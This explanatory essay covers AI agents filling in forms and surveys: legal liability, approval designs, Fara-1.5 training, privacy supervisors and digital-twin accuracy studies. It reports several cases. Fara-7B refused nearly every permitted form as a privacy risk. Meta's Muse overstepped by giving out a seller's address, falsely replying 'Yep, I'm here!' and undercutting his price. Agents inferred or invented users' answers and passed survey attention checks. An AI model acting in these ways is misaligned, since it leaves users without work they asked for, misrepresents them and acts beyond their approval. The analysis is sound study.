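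Asking people not to use AI probably helps, but estimates of how much vary. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites research in which clear instructions that gave reasons cut AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%, a drop of about a third. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys* cites a Prolific figure of a drop of more than 60%. In Xu and Malkin's survey, a request cut the number of suspected AI users on Prolific from four in fifty to none, a change small enough to be due to chance.

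Agents seem to be rare in surveys so far. A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports these figures and the objections of Sean Westwood, the political scientist whose own agent passed nearly all standard attention checks. He points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detection tool. Morning Consult's estimate for one month in 2025 was lower, around 0.01% of interviews. Xu and Malkin's higher figures include people who had a chatbot's help with even one written answer.

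AI agents may not stay rare among survey respondents, and quality checks won't guarantee that they do. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026) reports that when the company's researchers ran real agents through their survey, the agents matched or beat the average human on nearly every quality measure.

Pew relies more on choosing its own respondents and limiting what they can earn. Kennedy calculates that a person running five bot accounts could in theory make $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only $22 from Pew, which invites people by post and gives each of them one account. This approach is a good defense against fraud, but it does less to stop a tired, genuine panel member from letting a browser agent answer, since the payment is $11 either way.

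### Who answers for a false declaration

A landlord isn't studying Dana's opinions, so the argument about surveys is weaker for her rental application. The argument about vouching still applies to the last box, which reads "I declare that the above is true." Ticking it makes her answerable for the form and gives her a reason to read it before she submits it. If the agent ticks the box, she may still be answerable for a form that nobody has read.

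American contract law has long allowed software to bind people to contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, applies to programs that act without a person reviewing each step. If somebody programs a computer to reorder stock, the order it sends counts as that person's order. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents can probably bind their users in the same way.

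Reordering stock is a simple case because the owner chose the rule that the computer follows. *The Load-Bearing Word*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, examines the related federal law, which protects a contract made through an electronic agent if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute doesn't define that phrase. Attribution is hardly in question when software does exactly what somebody specified, but it is when an agent infers an answer that the user never specified. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that an agent could overstep its authority by filling gaps in its instructions, leaving the user with obligations they never intended. Dana's agent filled such a gap when it told the landlord that she earned 3,800 a month.

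She might find that hard to undo. The Act covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, as when Dana mistypes her income into the landlord's automated system. If her own agent enters the wrong figure, she has to rely on the terms of any contract and the ordinary law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Act more broadly, as letting people escape an agent's transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error.

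A false statement can have consequences beyond the contract, and these often depend on what the person knew or how careful they were. Suppose Dana's agent applies for life insurance in Britain and answers "No" to smoking, when in fact she has a few cigarettes at parties. The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 requires her to take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts. If she was careless, and the insurer charged 200 when it would otherwise have charged 300, it can scale down a claim in the same proportion:

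payment = claim × 200 / 300

The insurer would then pay two-thirds of the claim. If she knew that a relevant answer was untrue, or didn't care whether it was, it can refuse to pay anything. The Act is older than AI agents and doesn't mention them, but someone who never looked at the answers may struggle to show that they took reasonable care.

Some official forms require signers to declare that they have read what they are signing. On the US individual tax return, Form 1040, taxpayers declare under penalties of perjury that they have examined the return and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. Signing a false return is a crime only if done willfully. A taxpayer whose agent misread a payslip would still owe the tax, but that mistake alone wouldn't make them guilty. However, a taxpayer who signs without opening the return has falsely declared that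 they examined it. Applicants for US citizenship certify that they provided or authorized the answers and that they understand them. A person who prepares the application for someone else signs a separate declaration.

The organization receiving a form may also refuse to deal with agents. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent. According to Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*, the court held that a user's permission doesn't override a merchant's express ban. This is an early ruling about access to a website, and it didn't depend on whether what the agent entered was true. Still, it suggests that Dana's consent may not be enough if a letting site's terms exclude agents.

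### Bans and labels

Critics reply that such bans mainly affect honest users. When Xu and Malkin's survey asked people not to use AI, Claude's agent stopped in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's completed only seven. Nearly all the agents that finished a survey then disclosed that they were AI. A researcher who discards every response marked as AI-assisted will lose those responses and keep any whose AI use was concealed. By contrast, none of the human participants on Prolific reported using AI, including the five whom Xu and Malkin suspected of it.

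Detection can also catch people who have a good reason for using software. Prolific tells researchers not to use its bot checks in studies where participants need accessibility tools. Somebody who finds it hard to type or to read a long page might not take part without an agent.

A ban would also do little about careless humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who has studied bad online data for more than ten years and attributes most of it to people. *Who Answered This Survey?* objects that treating delegation as misconduct puts the burden on the participant, when the problem is often a tedious or badly paid survey.

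An alternative would be to label such answers openly as "answered by an agent". Suppose 900 people answer a question themselves and 50% say yes, while another 100 have agents answer and 70% of those say yes. Without labels, the researcher reports 52% and can't see the error. Labels would let the researcher report 50% from the 900 people and show the agents' answers separately. AAPOR and the Insights Association already expect researchers to identify AI-created data, and labels would give them the information to do it. Labels would work best on individual answers, since an agent may have copied a person's age from a document but guessed their opinion of drones.

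People will use such a label only if they lose little by being honest. Xu and Malkin promised that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect anyone's pay, but a panel that forbids AI can hardly promise the same. A landlord with forty applicants might quietly prefer those with unlabeled forms.

Labels also work better for answers than for declarations. "Importance of quiet: 2, estimated by an agent" is a true statement, and the landlord can decide how much weight to give it. But if the form says "I declare that the above is true, ticked by an agent", the landlord can't tell whether Dana has vouched for anything. A form that allowed agents would still have to leave that box to her, and she could tick it honestly only after reading the agent's answers in the other four.

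## The case for drafts that the person completes and approves

If Dana has to read her agent's four answers before she can honestly tick the last box, she may as well correct them. Under the middle view, therefore, the agent drafts the form, Dana fills in what only she knows, and nothing reaches the landlord until she approves it. Supporters don't need to settle whether agents in general should answer for people, because they can decide differently for a date of birth than for a rating of quiet.

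### A form in six steps

The agent first sorts the fields by kind, then copies recorded facts, such as date of birth, from a document or saved profile.

The agent also has to decide whether the recipient should have a fact before entering it. Suppose the landlord's form has an optional box for health conditions, and Dana's email contains a letter from an asthma clinic. The agent could fill in the box accurately, but Dana would leave it blank, so even an accurate entry would differ from her own answer.

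Next, the agent asks for whatever is missing, ideally in one message. If it infers an answer instead, it marks the entry with its evidence so Dana can see which entries are guesses. Finally, the agent treats permission to fill in the form as separate from permission to submit it, and submits only after Dana has checked the answers and approved.

Dana's application might then go like this:

| Field | What the agent does | What Dana sees |
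|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Copies it | 14/03/1991, "from your saved profile" |
| Monthly income | Adds up the payslips and asks about the rest | "Payslips show 3,400 before tax. Should I count your freelance work?" |
| Smoker? | Drafts an answer and marks it as a guess | No, "guessed from your purchases and an old message about giving up" |
| Importance of quiet, 1 to 5 | Leaves it blank and asks | "How important is quiet to you?" |
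| "I declare that the above is true" | Leaves it unticked | An empty box |

Dana answers two questions, checks one guess and ticks one box, which might take her a minute. The landlord gets 3,400 and 4 instead of 3,800 and 2. The smoking entry still depends on her reading the note and remembering the cigarettes at parties.

The agent could have proposed a 2 for quiet, with the note "because you have lived above a bar for three years". Dana would probably have spotted the bad reasoning, but she would also have seen the agent's number before thinking of her own, and a 3 might then have seemed a reasonable compromise. A blank box avoids that, though it takes a little more work.

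### An agent trained to ask

Microsoft has trained small browser agents to do two of these steps, asking for missing answers and getting permission to submit. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The previous model, Fara-7B, always stopped before an irreversible action such as submitting a form, but the new ones can go ahead once the user approves.

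The models learned by imitating OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which attempted many web tasks while a language model played the user and supplied missing details when asked. Automatic checks then removed any attempt that failed the task, wasted steps or went ahead where the agent should have consulted the user. The checks were therefore supposed to remove attempts in which the agent invented personal details it should have asked for.

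Live websites are a bad place to practice irreversible actions because any booking made there is real. The team therefore built six working replicas of sites that normally require signing in, covering email, calendars, media streaming, marketplaces, scheduling and the management of machine-learning experiments. A coding agent wrote each replica from recordings of people using such a site, and human reviewers typically sent the replica back for corrections three to five times. For tasks that changed something, the researchers could compare the replica's database before and after to check that the agent had made the intended change and no other.

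Much of the practice with forms came from 133 real forms made with Tally, an online form builder, and filled in with the details of invented people. This produced 8,505 attempts that passed the checks. They averaged about 27 steps, and the agent asked the user at least one question in 71% of them.

The rule for when to ask has three conditions. The user must have permitted the irreversible action, given all the details of the task, and given all the personal information that the form requires. Each condition is either met or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. Four of them show how the rule works:

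| What the user has given | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither details nor permission | "Please book me a flight" | Ask for the required details on each page, then ask permission to submit |
| All details, no permission | A workshop registration with the date, name, email and phone number | Fill in everything, then ask permission to submit |
| Some details, and permission | A sign-up request with a name and email, ending "You can submit it" | Fill in what it has, ask for the rest, then submit |
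| All details, and permission | A support form with every answer supplied, ending "Submit it" | Fill in and submit without pausing |

In one of the other four cases, the user has given permission and the details of the task but not their personal information. Oddly, the published instruction is to fill in what is available and submit, with no mention of asking the user.

In one example from the training data, a user, Amanda Foster, tells the agent to submit a feedback form about Olga Petrova. She wants every rating to be "Meets expectations" except innovation, which is "Unacceptable". The agent enters the ratings and then reaches a required question she hasn't covered, about what Petrova could do better. It asks Foster for the exact comment, although a language model could easily have written one about innovation that fitted the ratings. The agent then types in her reply word for word and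 submits the form without asking for permission again, because she has already given it.

Under the same rule, Dana's request to "apply for the flat on Mill Road" would not count as permission to submit, just as "book me a flight" does not. Her rating for quiet would count as missing, however long she had lived above the bar. But the rule distinguishes only between information the user has provided and information that is missing. Fara works from the conversation and what is on the screen, so it has little other information. An assistant with three years of someone's email could infer many answers, and the rule gives no guidance on those. The rule also doesn't treat declarations separately, so if Dana had written "submit it when it's complete", an agent following it might tick the last box as part of submitting.

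### What the Fara tests measured

The clearest result on forms comes from cases in which the user had supplied every answer and permitted submission, so the agent had nothing to infer. Fara-7B scored 0% because it refused nearly every form as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new form data scored roughly 80% on forms held back from training, which means it still failed about one attempt in five.

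Awadallah and colleagues also tested the models on more general web tasks, and the table gives the percentage completed. The first three rows are benchmarks on live websites, and the last is a set of new tasks on the six replicas.

| Test | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5 (9 billion) | Fara-1.5 (27 billion) | GPT-5.4, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 73.5 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 34.1 | 63.4 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
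| WebTailBench v1.5 | 24.1 | 32.3 | 40.2 | 57.4 |
| Replica sites | 18.8 | 71.8 | not reported | 79.4 |

The live-website benchmarks don't show whether the models ask good questions. Nobody was there to reply, so whenever a Fara-1.5 model asked something, the testing software sent a fixed message telling it to carry on without making anything up or taking an unauthorized step. WebTailBench's scoring gave no credit for asking, but it did count stopping as a success if the agent lacked information it needed to finish properly. The original version had penalized agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details.

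In the analysis of failures, an AI judge sorted errors into types, one of which was claiming an action that never happened or making up information about the user. Among the WebTailBench attempts that contained errors, this type appeared in 6.6% of the smallest Fara-1.5 model's, 2.3% of the largest's and 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. Larger models seem to invent less, but the category is too broad to show how often any of them made up an answer on a form.

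### Deciding what to leave out

With Dana's letter from the asthma clinic, the agent has the answer but should withhold it, so Fara's rule doesn't help. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024), from Google and Google DeepMind, addresses that problem. Contextual integrity is a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information in a given setting, so no fact is private or public in itself. For instance, a patient's medical history can properly go to a doctor but not to a prospective employer.

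The researchers compared a self-censoring design, in which one language model filled in the form and was told to leave out anything inappropriate, with designs that added a supervisor. The supervisor was a separate call to the model that decided on each field before the form-filling part could see it. The simplest supervisor gave only a decision, while another was told to explain its reasoning first. The most elaborate wrote an "information flow card", which listed whose information it was, who would send and receive it, what kind it was and its purpose, and then judged the field against social norms. A supervisor could also decide to ask the user.

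A language model invented all the people in the test, giving each of them values for 51 kinds of information. It also wrote 126 seven-field forms for 14 situations, such as opening a bank account or subscribing to a clothes shop's newsletter. Eight human raters judged which information each situation required, and where they disagreed, the label for the correct decision was usually "unsure". Even after the researchers settled some cases by looking at the law, about a quarter of the labels were "unsure".

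They scored each assistant on two measures:

utility = necessary fields filled in correctly / all necessary fields

leakage = unnecessary fields filled in / all unnecessary fields

Suppose four of a form's seven fields are necessary. An assistant that fills in three of those correctly, and also fills in one of the three unnecessary fields, has a utility of 0.75 and a leakage of 0.33. An ideal assistant would score 1 and 0. The table compares the self-censoring design with the supervisor that used the card.

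| Model | Self-censoring: leakage | Self-censoring: utility | Supervisor with card: leakage | Supervisor with card: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Large | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Having a supervisor decide what to share, instead of the part that filled in the form, nearly eliminated leakage in all four models. Most of the reduction came from adding any supervisor, and with Gemini Ultra even the simplest one cut leakage to 0.03. The effect on utility varied. Gemma had failed to follow its instructions to withhold information. Under supervision, it withheld every unnecessary answer but also omitted or got wrong a third of the necessary ones.

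The experiment assumed that the assistant already had every necessary answer, so it didn't test inference. It also asked raters what people in general would expect, since contextual integrity is about shared norms. Most tenants might be happy to tell a landlord about a cat, but an assistant that follows the norm will also tell the landlord when a tenant would rather keep the cat private.

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Consumer products have since added similar checks, though their makers may not have taken the idea from this work. When ChatGPT uses tools supplied by a website, it explains what sensitive information it will share, where it will send it and why, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. An information flow card contains similar details, but here the user makes the decision. In Muse,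 a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, a separate agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet.

### The seller who wasn't home

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, by Grantham-Philips (2026) for the Associated Press, reports a real case involving Muse that autumn. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let the agent handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a stranger's offer and gave out Robb's address, and within a day the buyer was outside his house late at night. Muse then sent the buyer the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and knew none of this.

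The agent gave the correct address, but its answer was wrong because Robb would have waited. He had expected to decide which offer to accept before anyone learned where he lived. A supervisor that reasoned from general norms might have allowed the agent's answer, since Robb had entered the address in his Marketplace profile as the pickup address and a buyer needs to know where to collect a keyboard.

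"Yep, I'm here!" is a different kind of error. Sellers usually write this when a buyer arrives, and it would have been a good prediction of Robb's reply on an evening when he was at home. Muse also appeared to suggest to another buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum. In that case, it didn't follow a written instruction.

Robb later learned that the address had gone out because of an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. He had assumed that the agent would check with him anyway. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) could give that impression, since it says that the agent checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. But lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized can go ahead, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and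 SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel compares outgoing actions with policies that already authorize them. If Robb's permission covered the Marketplace account in general, the agent could therefore have sent this buyer the address without asking him.

Meta also gives users a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. That record helps users work out what went wrong, but Robb needed to be asked before the address went out. One incident can't show how often agents fail to ask, but it does show why permission to use an account is a poor substitute for approval of a particular answer.

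### What current agents ask permission for

Other companies also separate access from action. By default, the user must approve each new website that ChatGPT's cloud browser visits, but can switch to automatic approval or to "always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Under all of these settings, the user must still confirm any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment.

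Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for Claude's browser extension. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action or, in an older version of the side panel, gets approval for a whole plan. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, it relies mainly on its own safety check of each action. In "skip" mode, it doesn't pause to ask for approval. The guide also says that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it enters potentially sensitive information, but given the description of skip mode, a cautious user would not rely on being asked. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an "Always allow" switch for each function in the company's Work agent, which often asks clarifying questions before it starts a longer task.

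| Agent | What can go ahead without a new question | What still needs the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Visits to websites the user has allowed | Bookings, payments and other commitments |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode | Actions that pass Claude's safety check | Entering potentially sensitive information, granting authorizations |
| Muse | Lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized | More sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases |
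| Mistral's Work | Functions set to "Always allow" | Functions left on manual approval |

These are the makers' descriptions of how their agents should behave, and Robb's experience shows that users may understand them differently. It also isn't always obvious how these descriptions apply to a form. Anthropic recommends form-filling as a simple task for new users to start with, but strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage sensitive information such as financial accounts. Either piece of advice could apply to Dana's rental application, because it is a simple form that contains her income.

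All of these rules depend on what an action does or how sensitive the information is, not on whether the agent looked up an answer or guessed it. Dana's passport number would probably trigger a question, although the agent would be copying it from a document. The agent's guess of 2 for quiet is neither sensitive nor irreversible, so it could go into the form without comment. If the agent then asked whether to submit the application, she would have one chance to notice it. Of these companies' features, Chrome's suggestions from Gmail come closest to marking entries with their source, but they are copied facts, not guesses.

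### Too many questions, or too little attention

People who would let the agent answer object that stopping to ask the user questions and get approval defeats the purpose of using an agent. Futurism made this complaint about OpenAI's Operator, which asked for confirmation before important steps, so the user couldn't simply walk away. If Dana applies for a dozen flats and her agent asks two questions and requests approval for each form, it will interrupt her 36 times.

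The agent could cut that to 14 by saving her answers about income and quiet and, after the first form, asking only for her approval. This works as long as the questions stay the same. If the next landlord asks "Would you mind living on a busy street?", reusing her 4 is an inference again. Dana's preferences could also change during the search, so the agent should save the date of each answer.

Those who want the person's own answer have the opposite worry, that approval will be only nominal. Dana may see a page of plausible entries and press "submit" without considering any of them. The landlord would then have a form she had approved, containing an opinion she had never formed. Meta's executives concede part of this. Axios reports that they worry people who have to approve every small action will start to do so reflexively, which is one reason Muse lets some tasks through without approval.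 But Robb's standing permission was an even weaker form of approval, because he gave it before there was a buyer, an offer or a message.

The two objections are hard to satisfy together, since every extra confirmation makes the next one easier to approve without checking. Supporters of drafts can respond by asking for confirmation selectively, weighing harm against effort as those who would let the agent answer also do. The agent would ask Dana about freelance income and quiet, but would not ask her to confirm her date of birth separately. To choose well, though, it has to recognize which of its answers are weak.

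Nominal approval is also more of a worry for fields the agent has filled in than for fields it leaves empty. Experiments would have to show how often people catch a wrong answer that is already on the page. But if the box for quiet is empty and the form won't submit until Dana types a number, she has to give it at least a moment's thought and answer it herself.

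## How closely inferred answers match a person's own

If Dana's agent leaves the question about quiet blank, she has to answer it herself, and if the agent would have correctly guessed her 4, it has interrupted her unnecessarily. The three views first disagree about how often such guesses are right. The evidence below comes from research simulations, mostly with digital twins, and none of it involved an assistant filling in a real form. Most of the studies measured the gap directly by comparing the model's answers with each person's own.

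### Four ways to score a guess

The simplest score is exact agreement, the share of questions on which the inferred answer and the person's own are identical. It suits yes-or-no questions, but on a scale it treats an entry that is one point out the same as one that is four points out. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the answers / largest possible distance)

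Two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4. Dana's agent entered 2 for quiet where she would have entered 4, so its accuracy on that question is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

Researchers usually compute correlation across people, one question at a time. The correlation is high if the model gives higher answers for people who gave higher answers themselves, even if all the model's answers are too high. It is 1 for a perfect match in this sense and 0 if there is no relationship.

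The last score divides accuracy by retest consistency, which is how closely people repeat their answers when asked again. The reasoning is that nobody should expect a model to match people's answers more closely than they repeat them.

These scores can rank the same agents differently. Suppose five people answer a question with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three agents try to predict those answers.

| Person's own answer | Agent that always enters 3 | Agent that aims a point too high | Agent that swaps the extremes |
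|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Exact agreement** | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| **Accuracy** | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| **Correlation** | counted as 0 | 0.97 | −0.6 |

The agent that always enters 3 uses no information about the people it answers for. Its distances from their answers are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.2/4, or 70%. Even an agent that picks numbers at random would average 60% on this question.

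Dividing accuracy by retest consistency raises such figures further. If people repeat their own answers with 82% accuracy, the agent that always enters 3, which is 70% accurate, scores 0.70/0.82, or about 85%. It is then "85% as accurate as the person" without having any information about the person. Such a score means little without a comparison to the score of an agent that has no information about the person, or has only age, sex and similar details.

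Some researchers compute correlation across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. This can overstate how well a model captures differences between people. Almost everyone rates honesty in a partner above a shared taste in films, so a model that gave every user the typical answers would still produce answers that correlate well with each user's own.

### The first large tests

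The best-known early test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the first version of the paper reported that the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

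*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the figures from a later version: 83% with the two-hour interview alone, 86% with the interview and survey answers, and 74% with demographic details alone. On economic games, in which people decide how to divide money, the twins reached only 66%.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public data set by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several sessions, on topics including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They held back the answers to 88 questions and had a model predict them from each person's other answers. The 88 questions came mostly from classic psychology experiments and a survey about buying products. Participants later answered them again.

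With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the twins' accuracy on the held-back questions was 71.7%. The participants' accuracy in repeating themselves was 81.7%, so the twins reached about 88% of it. However, random answers were 59.2% accurate, which is already 72% of the retest figure. If random guessing counts as 0 and people's own consistency as 100, the twins score about 56:

(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) ≈ 0.56

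Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen combinations of model, format and training, and accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 71.9%.

### Nineteen studies of the same people

Both of these tests used existing surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, 2025) therefore ran 19 studies, many of them new, on people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and their digital twins. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, hiring, political donations, creativity and luxury goods. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, including how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

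Each twin was GPT-4.1 given about 500 of one person's earlier answers, which came to about 128,000 characters of text. Peng and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 with less information to find out what the personal data contributed.

| What produced the answers | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | |
| GPT-4.1, knowing nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.105 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.012 |
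| GPT-4.1 with all 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.002 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was fairly close to the same panel's retest figure of 0.817 on the earlier tasks. But nearly nine-tenths of their advantage over random choice came from GPT-4.1's general knowledge of people. The last gain, from hundreds of answers about personality, money and reasoning, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

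The personal data did improve correlation, though from a low base. The average across the 164 outcomes was 0.197 for the full twins. One way to picture that number is to take two people at random and ask the twins which of them gave the higher answer. If answers follow a bell curve, the chance of getting the order right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 56% for a correlation of 0.197. A coin would manage 50%.

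More data about people can improve how well a model orders them while hardly changing its accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with a question about feeling a lack of control, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. If one person answers 2 and another with similar demographics answers 4, a model that has only their demographics might enter 3 for both, which is one point off each time. A twin with the full data might enter 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. In the actual results for this question, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy went from 0.892 to 0.907.

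For a pollster or an advertiser, the ordering may be useful. Dana's landlord sees one form, and Dana needs her own number on it.

For a typical outcome, the twins' mean also differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error a researcher would expect from asking ten people.

### Facts, opinions and old answers

Twins do much better when the missing answers are facts about a person's life. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. For each of 500 participants, they gave three models up to 766 answers and had them predict the answers to 183 other questions. The survey's data license limited them to models they could run on their own machines.

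Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590. By the formula above, a model with a correlation of 0.590 puts two random people in the right order 70% of the time. In one set of tests, Qwen 3 had an accuracy of about 65% with no personal data, 70.6% with demographic details and 76.2% with all the personal data. The personal data therefore raised accuracy by almost 11 points, compared with 1.4 in the Columbia studies.

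The most likely reason is the kind of question asked. Only seven of the 183 German test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. The rest covered subjects such as work, housing, income, migration and health. Kinzinger and Hartmann also split the questions at random, so a model could often use answers on the same subject as the one it had to predict. A question about someone's mortgage is easy to answer if they have already said that they rent their home. The task is more like working out Dana's income from her payslips than guessing how she feels about noise.

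In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel to test a broader mix of questions, including ones on health, politics, religion, family and personality. They gave models information about panel members from before 2023 and compared the models' answers with those the same people gave in 2023. The table shows how often the answers matched exactly for a sample of 500 people.

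| What the model had | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 34 background details | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in wording | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |

A person's survey history again added only about two points beyond the background details. All the questions had a fixed set of options, and those with few options were easier to predict. The strongest predictor of the models' success was how much people in general agreed on a question. Where most people give the same answer, a form could also save its user trouble by suggesting that answer to everyone.

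Jia and colleagues also grouped the real respondents by their patterns of answers, then grouped the models' versions of them in the same way. The two sets of groups hardly overlapped. The models could come fairly close to the overall distribution of the panel's answers, but they did not reproduce which respondents answered alike.

### Seven answers instead of five hundred

Part of the problem may be that models make poor use of a long record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested this on shopping questions from the Twin-2K-500 data. Each question asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price, such as a 30-pack of Capri Sun juice pouches for $9.43.

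One system used 20 people's choices about 20 products to find out which of their earlier survey answers helped predict purchases. It first proposed six traits that might affect the purchases, then checked whether adding evidence about each one improved the predictions. Only two did, which were how much people hold back from spending and how much they dislike brands that everybody has. Together, these two traits drew on only seven of the survey questions. The system also wrote a rule for when to consider each trait.

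The researchers then tested the rule, without changing it further, on 30 new people and 20 new products. Participants had answered the purchase questions twice, so there were two sets of human answers to compare with.

| GPT-5.4-nano's input | Exact agreement, first answers | Exact agreement, second answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full survey history | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Seven relevant answers and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |

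People agreed with their own earlier answers 85.0% of the time. The shorter input therefore closed about a fifth, or slightly more, of the gap between the model's accuracy with the full history and that retest figure. This is encouraging for designers of agents, who can select the evidence for each field instead of giving the model everything. But an agent filling in a form would rarely have other people's answers to learn the rule from, unless its maker had collected them. The test also covered only 30 people and one kind of decision, and the improved model was still wrong about more than a third of the purchases.

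### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, most directly compare older and newer models. They began with 12 of the experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data, in which participants had seen one of two versions of a question. Because a digital twin can reproduce the average difference between the versions without any information about individuals, they looked only at differences among people who had seen the same version.

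With GPT-4.1-mini, the median correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.028, or practically zero. In one experiment, people choose between a safe and a risky option, and the wording stresses either gains or losses. The twins reproduced the well-known effect of this wording, which shifted their answers by about as much as it shifted the humans' (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76). But the correlation was only 0.003, so the twins' answers gave almost no information about which people preferred which option.

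Many of those experiments have little to do with a person's recorded traits, so Wang and colleagues tried an easier case, in which a person's political party is obviously relevant. In an earlier survey, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The table gives the average correlation between the models' answers and the participants', after removing the differences between the parties.

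| Older model | Correlation | Newer model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.190 | GPT-5.4 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | Llama 4 Scout | 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.195 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.187 |

GPT-5.4 also cut the error on the average differences between the groups from GPT-4.1-mini's 44.8 points to 23.3. It improved far less on individuals. By the formula used earlier, going from 0.190 to 0.222 raises the chance of putting two people in the right order from 56% to 57%. The models in each pair differ in size and design as well as age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a newer model.

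Other comparisons also found that newer models had not closed the gap between inferred answers and people's own by the spring of 2026. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, at an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Deng and colleagues gave the full survey histories to the larger GPT-5.4, which didn't clearly beat GPT-5.4-nano across both sets of answers. Models from later in 2026 could do better, but their makers would have to show this on individuals, because better predictions of group averages are little evidence that a model will fill in one user's form more accurately.

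The data may also limit accuracy even for a better model, because 500 survey answers may not contain a person's view on most new subjects. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method, on the same personal data. Unlike the twins, it could also learn from other participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. With 650 people to learn from, its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, even though they had seen no answers to the question. A cleverer method might still extract more from the data.

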